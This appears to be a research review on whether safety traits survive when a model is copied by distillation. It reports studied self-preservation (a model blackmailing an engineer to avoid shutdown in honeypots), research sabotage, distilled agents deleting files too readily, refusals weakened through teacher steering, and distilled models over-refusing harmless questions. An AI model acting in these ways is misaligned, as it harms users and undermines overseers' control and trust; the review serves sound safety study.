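Konig and colleagues measure how much of the weakening passed to the student by dividing the rise in the student's unsafe replies by the rise in the teacher's. With the most strongly steered Qwen teacher, the student's unsafe replies rose from 6 to 60 and the teacher's from 4 to 92, a transfer ratio of 54/88, or 0.61. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, and even then the ratio was no higher than 0.32.

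This is direct evidence that a change in refusing can pass through answers to harmless prompts. Konig and colleagues did not steer a teacher in a random direction for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to refusal and how much would come from training on any disturbed teacher. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies to the harmful requests were incoherent, though the Qwen teacher's replies did not have this problem.

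They also tested only weakened refusals. Every steered teacher they distilled had a negative steering strength, while a positive one would have made the teacher refuse more. These models also had little room to improve, since the control students gave only 2 and 6 unsafe replies. The theorem applies equally in both directions for small changes, so strengthened refusals should pass to students too. But fine-tuning on harmless material often weakens refusals by itself, which would add to a weakening and counteract a strengthening. The ratio of 0.61 for lost refusals therefore can't be used to predict the ratio for added ones.

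### Harm avoidance learned from science answers

Tang and Yen's setup is the closest to an outside copier's situation. Their students had different base models from the teachers, and the extraction data were correct answers to science questions.

Tang and Yen made the teachers from 22 unfinished sentences, each with a harm-avoiding and a harm-accepting ending. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The speaker then either holds the change until the risk is gone or treats two percent as low enough. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards the harm-avoiding endings and another towards the harm-accepting ones. They used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to push it towards the opposite ending and rewards it for producing the intended one anyway. They trained a control version on 22 sentences about matters such as list order and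 units of measurement.

The teachers then worked step by step through questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept the correct answers and trained three students on them, Qwen2.5-7B (an older relative of the teacher), Mistral's Ministral-8B, and Granite-4.1-8B. The table gives harm avoidance on ManagerBench, in percent, with the teachers' own scores in the bottom row.

| Model | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
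|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| *The teachers themselves* | | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |

The gap between the students of the two specially trained teachers is 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.2 for Ministral and 23.5 for Granite. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more random seeds, the gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the students ranked in the same order in every run.

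In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times if it accepts a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students, whose training data contained nothing about pedestrians or duties, listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose speed, partly because other leading firms had done so, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher refused the trade because the system had a duty to minimise harm.

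### How much of the gap is protective

With the original teacher's student as a baseline, each gap can be split into protection from the careful teacher and damage from the careless one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-avoiding teacher's student is 13.2 points above the baseline, and the remaining 14.5 points of the gap are damage. The next table shows this split for every pairing, including those with a second family of teachers that Tang and Yen built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The students in the last two rows trained on-policy and learned only from the teacher's scores.

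| Teachers | Student | Whole gap | Gain from the harm-avoiding teacher | Damage from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 15.2 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5 | 17.7 | −4.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
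| Qwen3-32B, scores only | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, scores only | Granite-4.1-8B | 9.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The protective gains are real in some pairings but smaller and less dependable than the headline gaps. Some are no larger than the shifts a change of seed can cause, and Tang and Yen did not repeat the original teacher's runs for the students trained on text. Their significance tests account for chance in the choice of scenarios but not in the training. They did repeat the on-policy runs, in which the harm-accepting teacher produced nearly all of the difference for Qwen2.5-7B and most of it for Granite.

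The gains were modest partly because the harm-avoiding Qwen3 teacher was not very different from the original model. Its training raised harm avoidance by 6 points, while the opposite training lowered it by 26. But the size of the change in a teacher poorly predicts what its students learn. All three of this teacher's students gained more than it had. The harm-avoiding Mistral teacher had changed by 11 points, yet its Granite student gained nothing. Tang and Yen don't explain the difference.

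Some of the gain also reflects general reluctance. ManagerBench includes scenarios in which only property is at risk and carrying on is the sensible choice. Granite carried on in 95% of these before distillation, in 86% after training on the original teacher's answers, and in 82% after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers.

The choice between two ordinary teachers may matter as much as any special training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.6% when trained on answers from the original Qwen3 teacher and 26.6% when trained on answers from the original Mistral teacher, though nobody had trained either teacher for the purpose. The two sets of answers may also differ in quality and in which questions survived the filter, so the 19-point difference isn't a clean measure of inherited values.

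The students' refusals showed no consistent pattern. Ministral complied with 39% of HarmBench requests after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher and 30% after learning from the harm-avoiding one, but with the Mistral teachers the order reversed, at 40% and 46%. The teachers refused about equally often, so there was little difference for students to inherit directly, but their refusals could still have changed indirectly. The Qwen3 teachers' students differed by 15 to 28 points in their willingness to put people at risk, and the less willing students might also have refused more dangerous requests, but they did not reliably do so.

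### Two percent of the positions

Since every answer was correct and none discussed safety, the difference must lie in how the teachers worded them. Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, had traced the effect in number sequences to divergence tokens, positions where two versions of a teacher would write different next words. Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens in the science answers. At each position, they gave both teachers the text so far and recorded each one's most likely next word. They counted the position as a divergence token if the actual word was the top prediction of the teacher that wrote the answer but not of the other teacher.

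About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and the words look ordinary. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. "Hold" and "outcome" were typical of the harm-avoiding teacher. A person reading the answers would be unlikely to spot the pattern.

Leaving the divergence tokens out of the loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not shrink it much. The protective effect also weakened sharply. Without the divergence tokens, the harm-avoiding teacher's students scored 51.3% and 46.3%, only 6 and 2 points above students trained on the original teacher's complete answers. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on a few words, although each figure comes from a single run.

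Tang and Yen also had each of the three starting models paraphrase the answers before training. In every combination, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's student, and Tang and Yen conclude that paraphrasing does not remove the effect. The effect may have persisted partly because the paraphrasing models kept most of the wording. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, about two thirds of the words from the divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

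When Granite rewrote the answers, however, all three students of the harm-avoiding teacher ended up 5 to 7 points *less* harm-avoiding than the corresponding students of the original teacher. The gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers' students remained only because the latter were even less harm-avoiding. When Ministral rewrote the answers for Qwen2.5-7B, all three students fell 10 to 27 points below their starting model. The rewriter evidently adds tendencies of its own that can outweigh what the harm-avoiding teacher contributed.

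### What later training does

Copiers usually train a student for more than one round, so it matters whether a later round removes what the student learned. Tang and Yen tested this on students of the original and harm-accepting teachers, using 5,000 safety prompts from a public collection.

Harm avoidance rose for every student after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer of two replies. The Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher rose from 28% to 66%, and the Granite student of the original teacher rose from 45% to 73%. The gap between the two students shrank from 17 points to 7. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap barely shrank, from 15 points to 13.

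Plain fine-tuning on safety answers, by contrast, reduced harm avoidance to between 3% and 8% for all four students and raised compliance with HarmBench requests to 60% or more. The two Qwen2.5-7B students, which had different teachers, no longer differed because both had lost nearly all of their caution. Tang and Yen did not test either kind of later training on a student of a harm-avoiding teacher. But the original teacher's students had gained 10 and 21 points of harm avoidance from distillation, and a short period of ordinary fine-tuning removed more than they had gained. Harm avoidance learned from a harm-avoiding teacher could well be just as easy to remove.

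Copiers may also mix answers from several teachers. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen2.5-7B no longer differed detectably from a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. For Granite, they had to replace three quarters. If protection is diluted at a similar rate, a developer whose answers make up a small part of the mixture can't expect much influence on the copy.

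### Agents that delete too readily

Careless habits can also pass from one AI agent to another. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks in which the right answer was to delete a file, close an account or take a similarly final action. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs such as listing directories and writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "clean" and trained a student from the same base model on the rest.

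The student was tested on ambiguous jobs, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for its starting model. The rate ranged from 9% to 60% across the three training runs.

Part of the effect came from the brevity of the teacher's plans, because a student that imitates very short plans acts at once instead of looking into the problem. A student whose teacher had learned harmless tasks in a similarly brief style also became more destructive, reaching 16%. So Dang and colleagues built a second test in which the agent could investigate freely before acting and its actions took effect. The deletion-prone teacher's student acted destructively first in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible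 actions. That 20-point difference is the better estimate of how much destructiveness the student inherited.

The visible content of the plans doesn't explain how the habit passed. The deletion-prone teacher's plans named more cautious actions than the other set did, because the filter had removed the destructive plans. Dang and colleagues suggest that the choice of which prompts survived may have carried information about the habit, since the filter removed between 39% and 84% of this teacher's plans. But with larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed.

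### More data make a trait clearer

Student models in laboratory experiments typically learn from a few thousand answers, while a company copying a model may collect millions. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied the amount of training data. With little data, students tended to pick up a trait close to the teacher's, so a teacher with a preference for tigers might produce a student with a preference for lions. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal stood out from all the alternatives for 2 of 16 animals, and with 40,000 it did so for 14.

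How clearly the trait came through depended on the number of different examples. When Dong and colleagues repeated a smaller set more often, keeping the total amount of training the same, the trait came through less clearly. We would expect this from the two-parameter example, since each new answer rules out some of the other ways a student could match its teacher.

They also instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students only on the numbers it produced. The share of unsafe answers to 300 open questions rose from 2.0% in the control student to 10.7% with 10,000 training examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000. When asked how to make a quick buck, the control suggested selling unused belongings, while the most heavily trained student suggested an online scam. Yet the probability that a student would begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal such as "Sorry" stayed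 essentially unchanged. A large shift in a model's apparent values again did not change its refusals, at least by this rather narrow measure.

A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence about a large campaign. The tests of triggered refusals and of DeepSeek's censorship found no transfer through text, but they used 3,000 answers or fewer. Scale could help a developer who wants careful habits to spread, though nobody has yet shown that the transfer of a protective trait also grows with scale.

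### What decides whether a trait passes

A shared base model makes transfer much easier, but some traits pass without one. Granite learned harm avoidance from Qwen3's science answers. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was Claude, GPT or another model, then trained Google's Gemma on the teacher's output with all the names removed. They tried five identities, and after 100,000 examples the student's most likely answer about what it was matched the teacher's assigned identity in every case. Animal preferences also passed between model families, but more weakly. It is doubtful whether the deletion habit did. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2%, but the rate had risen even more in a Llama student of a harmless teacher, and Dang and colleagues did not test a Qwen student of a harmless teacher.

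How broadly a trait affects the teacher's answers probably matters more for refusals. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher to be destructive only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of the habit. That teacher had learned the habit weakly, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that triggered refusals did not pass through text. Refusing is also conditional, but Konig and colleagues could pass on a change in it because they subtracted the refusal direction from *every* answer the teacher wrote, including the harmless ones. The change was therefore active throughout the extraction data. In a normally trained model, the tendency to refuse presumably has little influence on an answer about sorting a list, so a student can learn little about refusing from that answer.

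Researchers have mostly studied harmful changes, so there is less evidence about protective ones. This doesn't show that protective changes pass less well. Of the Qwen3 teachers, the harm-avoiding one had the larger effect on students that learned from its text, relative to how much each teacher had changed. The evidence still lacks a test of a large protective change, or of any strengthening of refusals.

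Dang and colleagues came closest to the large protective change with a teacher that preferred reversible actions. Its student chose the reversible action in 83% of trials on one set of tasks, compared with 1% for the starting model. The filter had removed only destructive plans, so the student could see its teacher's careful choices and may have imitated them. That would not matter to a developer who wanted careful copies. But deletion was the correct action in these tasks, such as removing an account when policy required it, so the student had learned to be careful even when that meant doing the task wrong.

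## The case for putting reasons and stated values into answers

In the experiments so far, traits passed mostly through small differences in wording. A developer could try something more direct and train the teacher to give reasons.

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" shows a student model how to respond to only one kind of request. A student that has learned why a reply avoids some danger might apply the same reason to requests it has no examples of. On this view, the teacher should include reasons, or plain statements of what it values, in its answers to harmless questions, because those are the answers copiers collect.

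### Three answers about pool chemicals

Suppose a homeowner asks where to store pool chlorine tablets and acid over the winter. The question is harmless, and the teacher could answer it in three ways.

| Version | Text of the answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Keep them in separate cupboards, both cool, dry and locked. |
| With a reason | The same, then: If the two mix, they give off chlorine gas, which could injure you or your neighbours. |
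| With a stated value | The same, then: I don't want anyone to get hurt, least of all people who had no say in how you store these. |

A student model can learn from the plain answer where to keep pool chemicals, but little about why, because the advice to use a locked cupboard could come from concern for children, fear of lawsuits or a wish to keep the tablets dry.

The reason narrows down what the student might learn by connecting the advice to an injury. A student that learns this connection could apply it to other cleaning products, or to a ladder on wet ground. To extend it to refusing a request for a chemical weapon, though, the student has to treat injury as something to prevent. That isn't strictly required by the sentence about chlorine gas, which is much the same as the warning on the tub's label. The sentence also explains what the mixture does, so in less familiar areas of chemistry,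 explaining a danger could pass on dangerous knowledge along with the caution.

The stated value applies directly to the weapons request, since a weapon hurts people who had no say. But it is only a claim the model makes about itself. Training rewards the student for stating this value after a question about pool chemicals, and the student can do that without behaving differently anywhere else.

The position of the reason may matter too. A model writes one token at a time, so the reason can influence the advice only if it comes first.

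### What reasons added in Anthropic's own training

The best evidence that models learn more from reasons than from bare examples comes from a developer training its own model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent takes drastic steps to protect its goals or itself. In one fictional scenario, Claude reads company emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and could threaten to reveal his affair.

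The evaluation used three honeypots, tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. One was the blackmail scenario, and the others involved sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate after fine-tuning on different texts.

| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
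| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with more ethical deliberation | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

For the second row, Claude responded to thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these helped surprisingly little. For the third row, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, telling the model among other things to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. With this instruction, the model explained more fully in its replies why the tempting action was wrong. The researchers deleted the instruction before training. The results were similar when each set contained 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

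The last row is the most relevant to copying. In this "difficult advice" set, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The set matched a set of honeypot dilemmas 28 times its size and did best on a broader automated assessment of conduct, where the honeypot sets had hardly improved results. The researchers had turned extended thinking off, so the explanations were in the visible answer. A copier could therefore collect text like this even from a company that hides its models' reasoning traces.

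It is less clear that the *reasons* caused the improvement. The bare demonstrations included some reasons too. In one printed example, the model declines to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity". The comparison is therefore between a little deliberation and a lot. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer in the advice set under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should think and behave, and then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so answers that mention good values only superficially may teach very little.

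The result may also be hard to apply to copies, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the advice and then trained on it. Blank and colleagues passed on a love of cats in much the same way. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from wording that affects only a model with the same parameters, and a copier who starts from Qwen or Llama would probably lose that part.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence for putting reasons into answers, because Anthropic had trained that model on dilemmas built to resemble the test.

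### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers used fiction because a narrator can show a character's motives as well as its actions.

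Answers to users may work less well than documents for this purpose. When Kutasov and colleagues turned the same documents into chats in which a user asked the model about its values, the trained models recalled the constitution less accurately. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. Extraction data consist of chats, so the student gets any stated values in the format that worked less well for teaching facts.

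### The same answers can teach different values

A plain answer about pool chemicals is consistent with several motives, and the documents a model is trained on beforehand can determine which one it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a Llama base model. One was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

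The first model went on to favour affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were weaker in models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats.

Li and colleagues then used the method, called midtraining because it comes between a model's initial training and its fine-tuning, against agentic misalignment. They wrote 41 million tokens of documents explaining, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Training on these documents and then fine-tuning on short conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With no documents, and only conversations that included written-out reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. But as the number of conversations grew towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents.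 That is encouraging for the proposal, because it means that enough examples with visible reasoning can sometimes reduce misbehaviour nearly as much by themselves.

Another experiment tested whether explained rules work better than bare ones. It compared three versions of the document set, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did better against one fault, in which a model distorts its own safety policy to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

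The teacher may have been trained on millions of tokens about why it should behave as it does, but the student is trained only on the teacher's answers. The cheese result suggests that what the student's starting model was trained on will then determine how it interprets those answers. Two copiers could train different starting models on the same plain answers and get students with different values. This is a good argument for putting the reason in the answer, since otherwise it may not reach the student.

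### Small amounts of contrary training

Further tests of midtraining are much less favourable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter with rules about fairness or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

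When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% for a second model, which was trained with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) showing the assistant choosing the cheapest crew against the charter. In conversation, though, the second model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

Baines and colleagues also tested the proposal's central claim, that a model can apply an explained principle to cases not covered by its training examples. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about the charter raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them.

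Later training on unrelated skills may also remove the effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but that training rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* covers a case closer to what a copier would do. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fiction and articles about AIs that choose well or badly, then trained it on mathematics and coding with no safety material. The documents still affected its answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them. But on realistic agent tasks, models scored about the same whether they had been trained on documents about good AIs, documents about bad AIs, or neither.

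These documents showed AIs making particular choices, good in one set and bad in the other, without explaining a full set of principles. OpenAI leaves open that other kinds of document might carry over better. Still, a copier who wants a coding model will usually train it further on code.

### Attitudes that spread from first-person replies

The student learns to produce answers as its own, which the work on documents leaves out because documents lack this feature. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied this with beliefs borrowed from cognitive therapy. GPT-4o wrote 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of somebody who believes they are incapable. It wrote similar sets for five other beliefs, such as that they are capable or unlovable. The reactions almost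 never named the belief.

Ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were each trained on one set of replies at a time. On a questionnaire about matters the replies had not covered, such as how people explain events or cope with them, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. The belief also changed their behaviour on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained on the "incapable" replies said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones.

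This is close to copying in one way. The model that wrote the replies and the students came from different model families, so the effect did not depend on a shared base. The replies worked best when the model learned them as its own, which is how a student learns its teacher's answers. When the same sentences were presented as examples on a worksheet, they had only 51% to 61% of the effect.

Two findings are less favorable to the proposal. Replacing some of the replies with neutral ones weakened the belief, and replacing them with replies from another belief weakened it more. The models also still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests, whichever belief they had learned. None of the six beliefs concerned harm to others, so a belief about harm might still affect refusals, but this is another case of a broad change in attitude with no visible change in refusals.

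A developer would also have trouble choosing which values to state. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of one value at a time, for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how far each model moved towards 66 values in all. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted this spread (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted it better (0.45). Training a model on a sentence about caring for people may therefore do little to make it refuse to build weapons, even if the two values sound similar. Liu and colleagues also cite work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

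### From a description to conduct

Stated values can help only if a model acts on things it has only read about itself. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, introduced the term out-of-context reasoning for a model's use of facts from its training that appear nowhere in the prompt. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the model a question in English, named Pangolin as the one replying, and checked whether the model answered in German.

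When trained on 300 copies of one description per chatbot, GPT-3 responded correctly at most 6% of the time, which Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise. With 300 different wordings, it responded correctly 17% of the time. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best model reached 9%. Acting on the descriptions was harder than repeating them, which even small models could do reliably.

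These models are old, and larger ones did better, so current models may do better still. But because wording has an effect, ending every answer with the same sentence about caring for people is probably the least effective way to apply the idea. The model would need to express the value in many different ways.

A model can also infer facts that its training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and name a food common there. Similarly, a student model might infer from thousands of careful answers that their writer cares about people's safety, even if no answer states this. However, Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each city and found the ability unreliable, especially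 in smaller models and for more complicated facts.

A model can also make this inference about itself. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* cites research in which a model trained to write insecure code later described its own code as insecure. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then put sample replies in its prompt as though it had written them. After replies in German, it was more likely to call itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, but it failed to name the other two. In a second experiment, GPT-4o was given examples that taught it to use words beginning with vowels. It learned this more readily if it had already been trained on descriptions of a chatbot with the same habit.

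Together, these results suggest an indirect way for values to reach a copy. The internet has a lot of text about Claude, including its constitution, and many starting models have presumably been trained on some of it. A student trained on enough of Claude's answers might infer that it is Claude, and then behave more like the Claude described in that text. Each step has some support in a small experiment, but Imran and colleagues worked with simple quirks, and none of these studies tests the whole chain in a copied model.

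### Copies that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

Some models take on other models' names. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when asked, with five naming OpenAI and four Anthropic. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, found the most suspicious replies in three Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max-0919. Qwen-Max often referred to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of trials, but in only 7% when Lee and colleagues excluded prompts that mentioned such names.

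A model's claim to be another model is weak evidence that it was copied from that model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash easily mistake themselves for Claude, and nobody supposes that OpenAI and Google built them by copying Claude. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) traces some of the confusion to general training text that mentions popular models. This explanation fits the figures from Lee and colleagues, in which the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, before any chat training, claimed a false identity in 29% of trials, against 8% for the chat version. Base models learn largely from web text, which contains many of ChatGPT's replies, and this could explain such gaps without the heavier distillation that Lee and colleagues infer.

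A name is also easy to remove. The base versions of Qwen2.5 claimed false identities in 17% to 21% of trials, while the chat versions did so in at most 0.1%.

A model can copy another model's name without copying its conduct, and the reverse. Tang and Yen trained student models on a teacher's science answers, and the students picked up its readiness to accept harm without being taught its name. Dong and colleagues got Gemma to adopt an assigned identity, but a model that has learned to call itself Claude won't necessarily refuse what Claude refuses. Lee and colleagues measured names and the similarity of answers in style, logic and content, which doesn't settle whether conduct was copied.

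There is some evidence that a model's name can affect its conduct. In one version of the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think part of its safety training had attached to the character called Claude. If so, someone who copies the model and trains the student to call itself something else might lose, perhaps unintentionally, some of whatever good conduct came with the name.

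A copy's statements about its own values are even weaker evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their behaviour with their actual behaviour across nine evaluations. The descriptions mostly fitted AI assistants in general, and asking in the first person made them more flattering but no more specific. A copy that says it cares about human safety may have learned this from its teacher, or it may just be writing what assistants usually write.

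### How much of a copier's data could contain reasons

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose every word of the training text. But a copier's data would be mostly code, with few reasons or statements of values. As a rough example, suppose a copier collects a million coding answers of 600 tokens each, and a reason or statement of values takes 30 tokens.

| Answers that include a reason | Tokens of reasons in the data | Share of all tokens |
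|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 3 million | 0.5% |
| Every answer | 30 million | 4.8% |

The total in the middle row, three million tokens, equals the size of Anthropic's whole difficult-advice set, so a large campaign could collect a substantial amount of this text even if most answers had none. But it could well teach less than the advice set did, because it would consist of one-line reasons spread over a hundred thousand answers about software. The advice set consisted of long, carefully revised discussions of ethical problems, and the student was trained on little else in that round.

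The evidence on dilution is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, neutral replies weakened the trained belief, and when Tang and Yen replaced half of one teacher's answers with another's, the inherited disposition disappeared in one of two students. But Baines and colleagues reversed a model's behaviour with only 2% of its examples, because the other 98% fitted either motive. If ordinary coding answers are similarly neutral about harm, a small share of answers that reveal a motive could make the student more cautious, though a few careless answers from another source could undo this. The 2% also demonstrated an actual choice in the same task that the test used, which is a much stronger signal than a remark about values in an answer about something else.

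The added length looks small for users. A 30-token reason makes the average answer 5% longer if it appears in every answer, and 0.5% longer if it appears in one out of ten. The harm to tone and usefulness is likely to be larger. Kutasov and colleagues print one randomly chosen example from the difficult-advice set, in which a security architect for a power grid asks what threshold to set for automatic defences. The answer is about 570 words long, declines to recommend a number, and suggests a meeting. There are sensible reasons for this, and some of the advice is good, but a programmer who regularly got such answers would probably switch to another model.

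None of these studies measures how users react, or whether the hesitation passes to a student. The comparison by Kini and colleagues gives some reason to worry that it could. The distilled models refused harmless moral questions more often than the chat models did, and answered only 52% correctly, against 70%. Nobody knows whether the teacher's deliberation caused this.

The easiest reasons to add are those that belong in a good answer anyway. A competent reply about storing passwords explains that a leak could expose people's accounts, and a script that deletes records can have a comment on why it makes a backup first. Users would hardly notice if a developer trained the model to give more of these reasons, and people copying the model would have little reason to remove them. But such reasons have little to do with refusing a request about chemical weapons. A stated value, such as not wanting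 anyone to get hurt, is much more relevant to that refusal, but it sounds odd in an answer about sorting a list. Reasons given in actual refusals would be more relevant still, but a copy can learn from them only if somebody sends harmful requests to the teacher model and keeps the replies.

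## The case for restricting access, since the copier decides what the copy keeps

A developer can put reasons and stated values into a teacher model's answers, but the copier decides whether the student model is trained on them. Anthropic and OpenAI try to make copying harder, on the assumption that their models' safeguards will not survive it.

AI developers have varied in how strongly they claim that copies lose a model's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic predicted that copies would probably lose Claude's. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that copiers had released copies "without proportionally robust safeguards", which would also be true if the copies had inherited some caution and their makers had added none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns only that copiers can reproduce capabilities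 without necessarily reproducing the safety measures. So the case for restricting access requires only that the copier controls most of what happens to a model's harmless answers, even if training on those answers can sometimes teach a copy to refuse.

The companies also have a commercial motive. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat this copying as a breach of contract because the copies would compete with their own products. They would presumably want to stop it even if every copy refused exactly what the original refused. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the American accusations and calls distillation a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet reports in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Neither the companies' commercial motive nor the ministry's objection makes the safety argument wrong.

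### What the copier controls

The copier chooses the prompts, drops unwanted answers and trains the student further. The choice of prompts alone determines which of the teacher's habits appear in the data. The teacher's developer controls only the wording of the answers.

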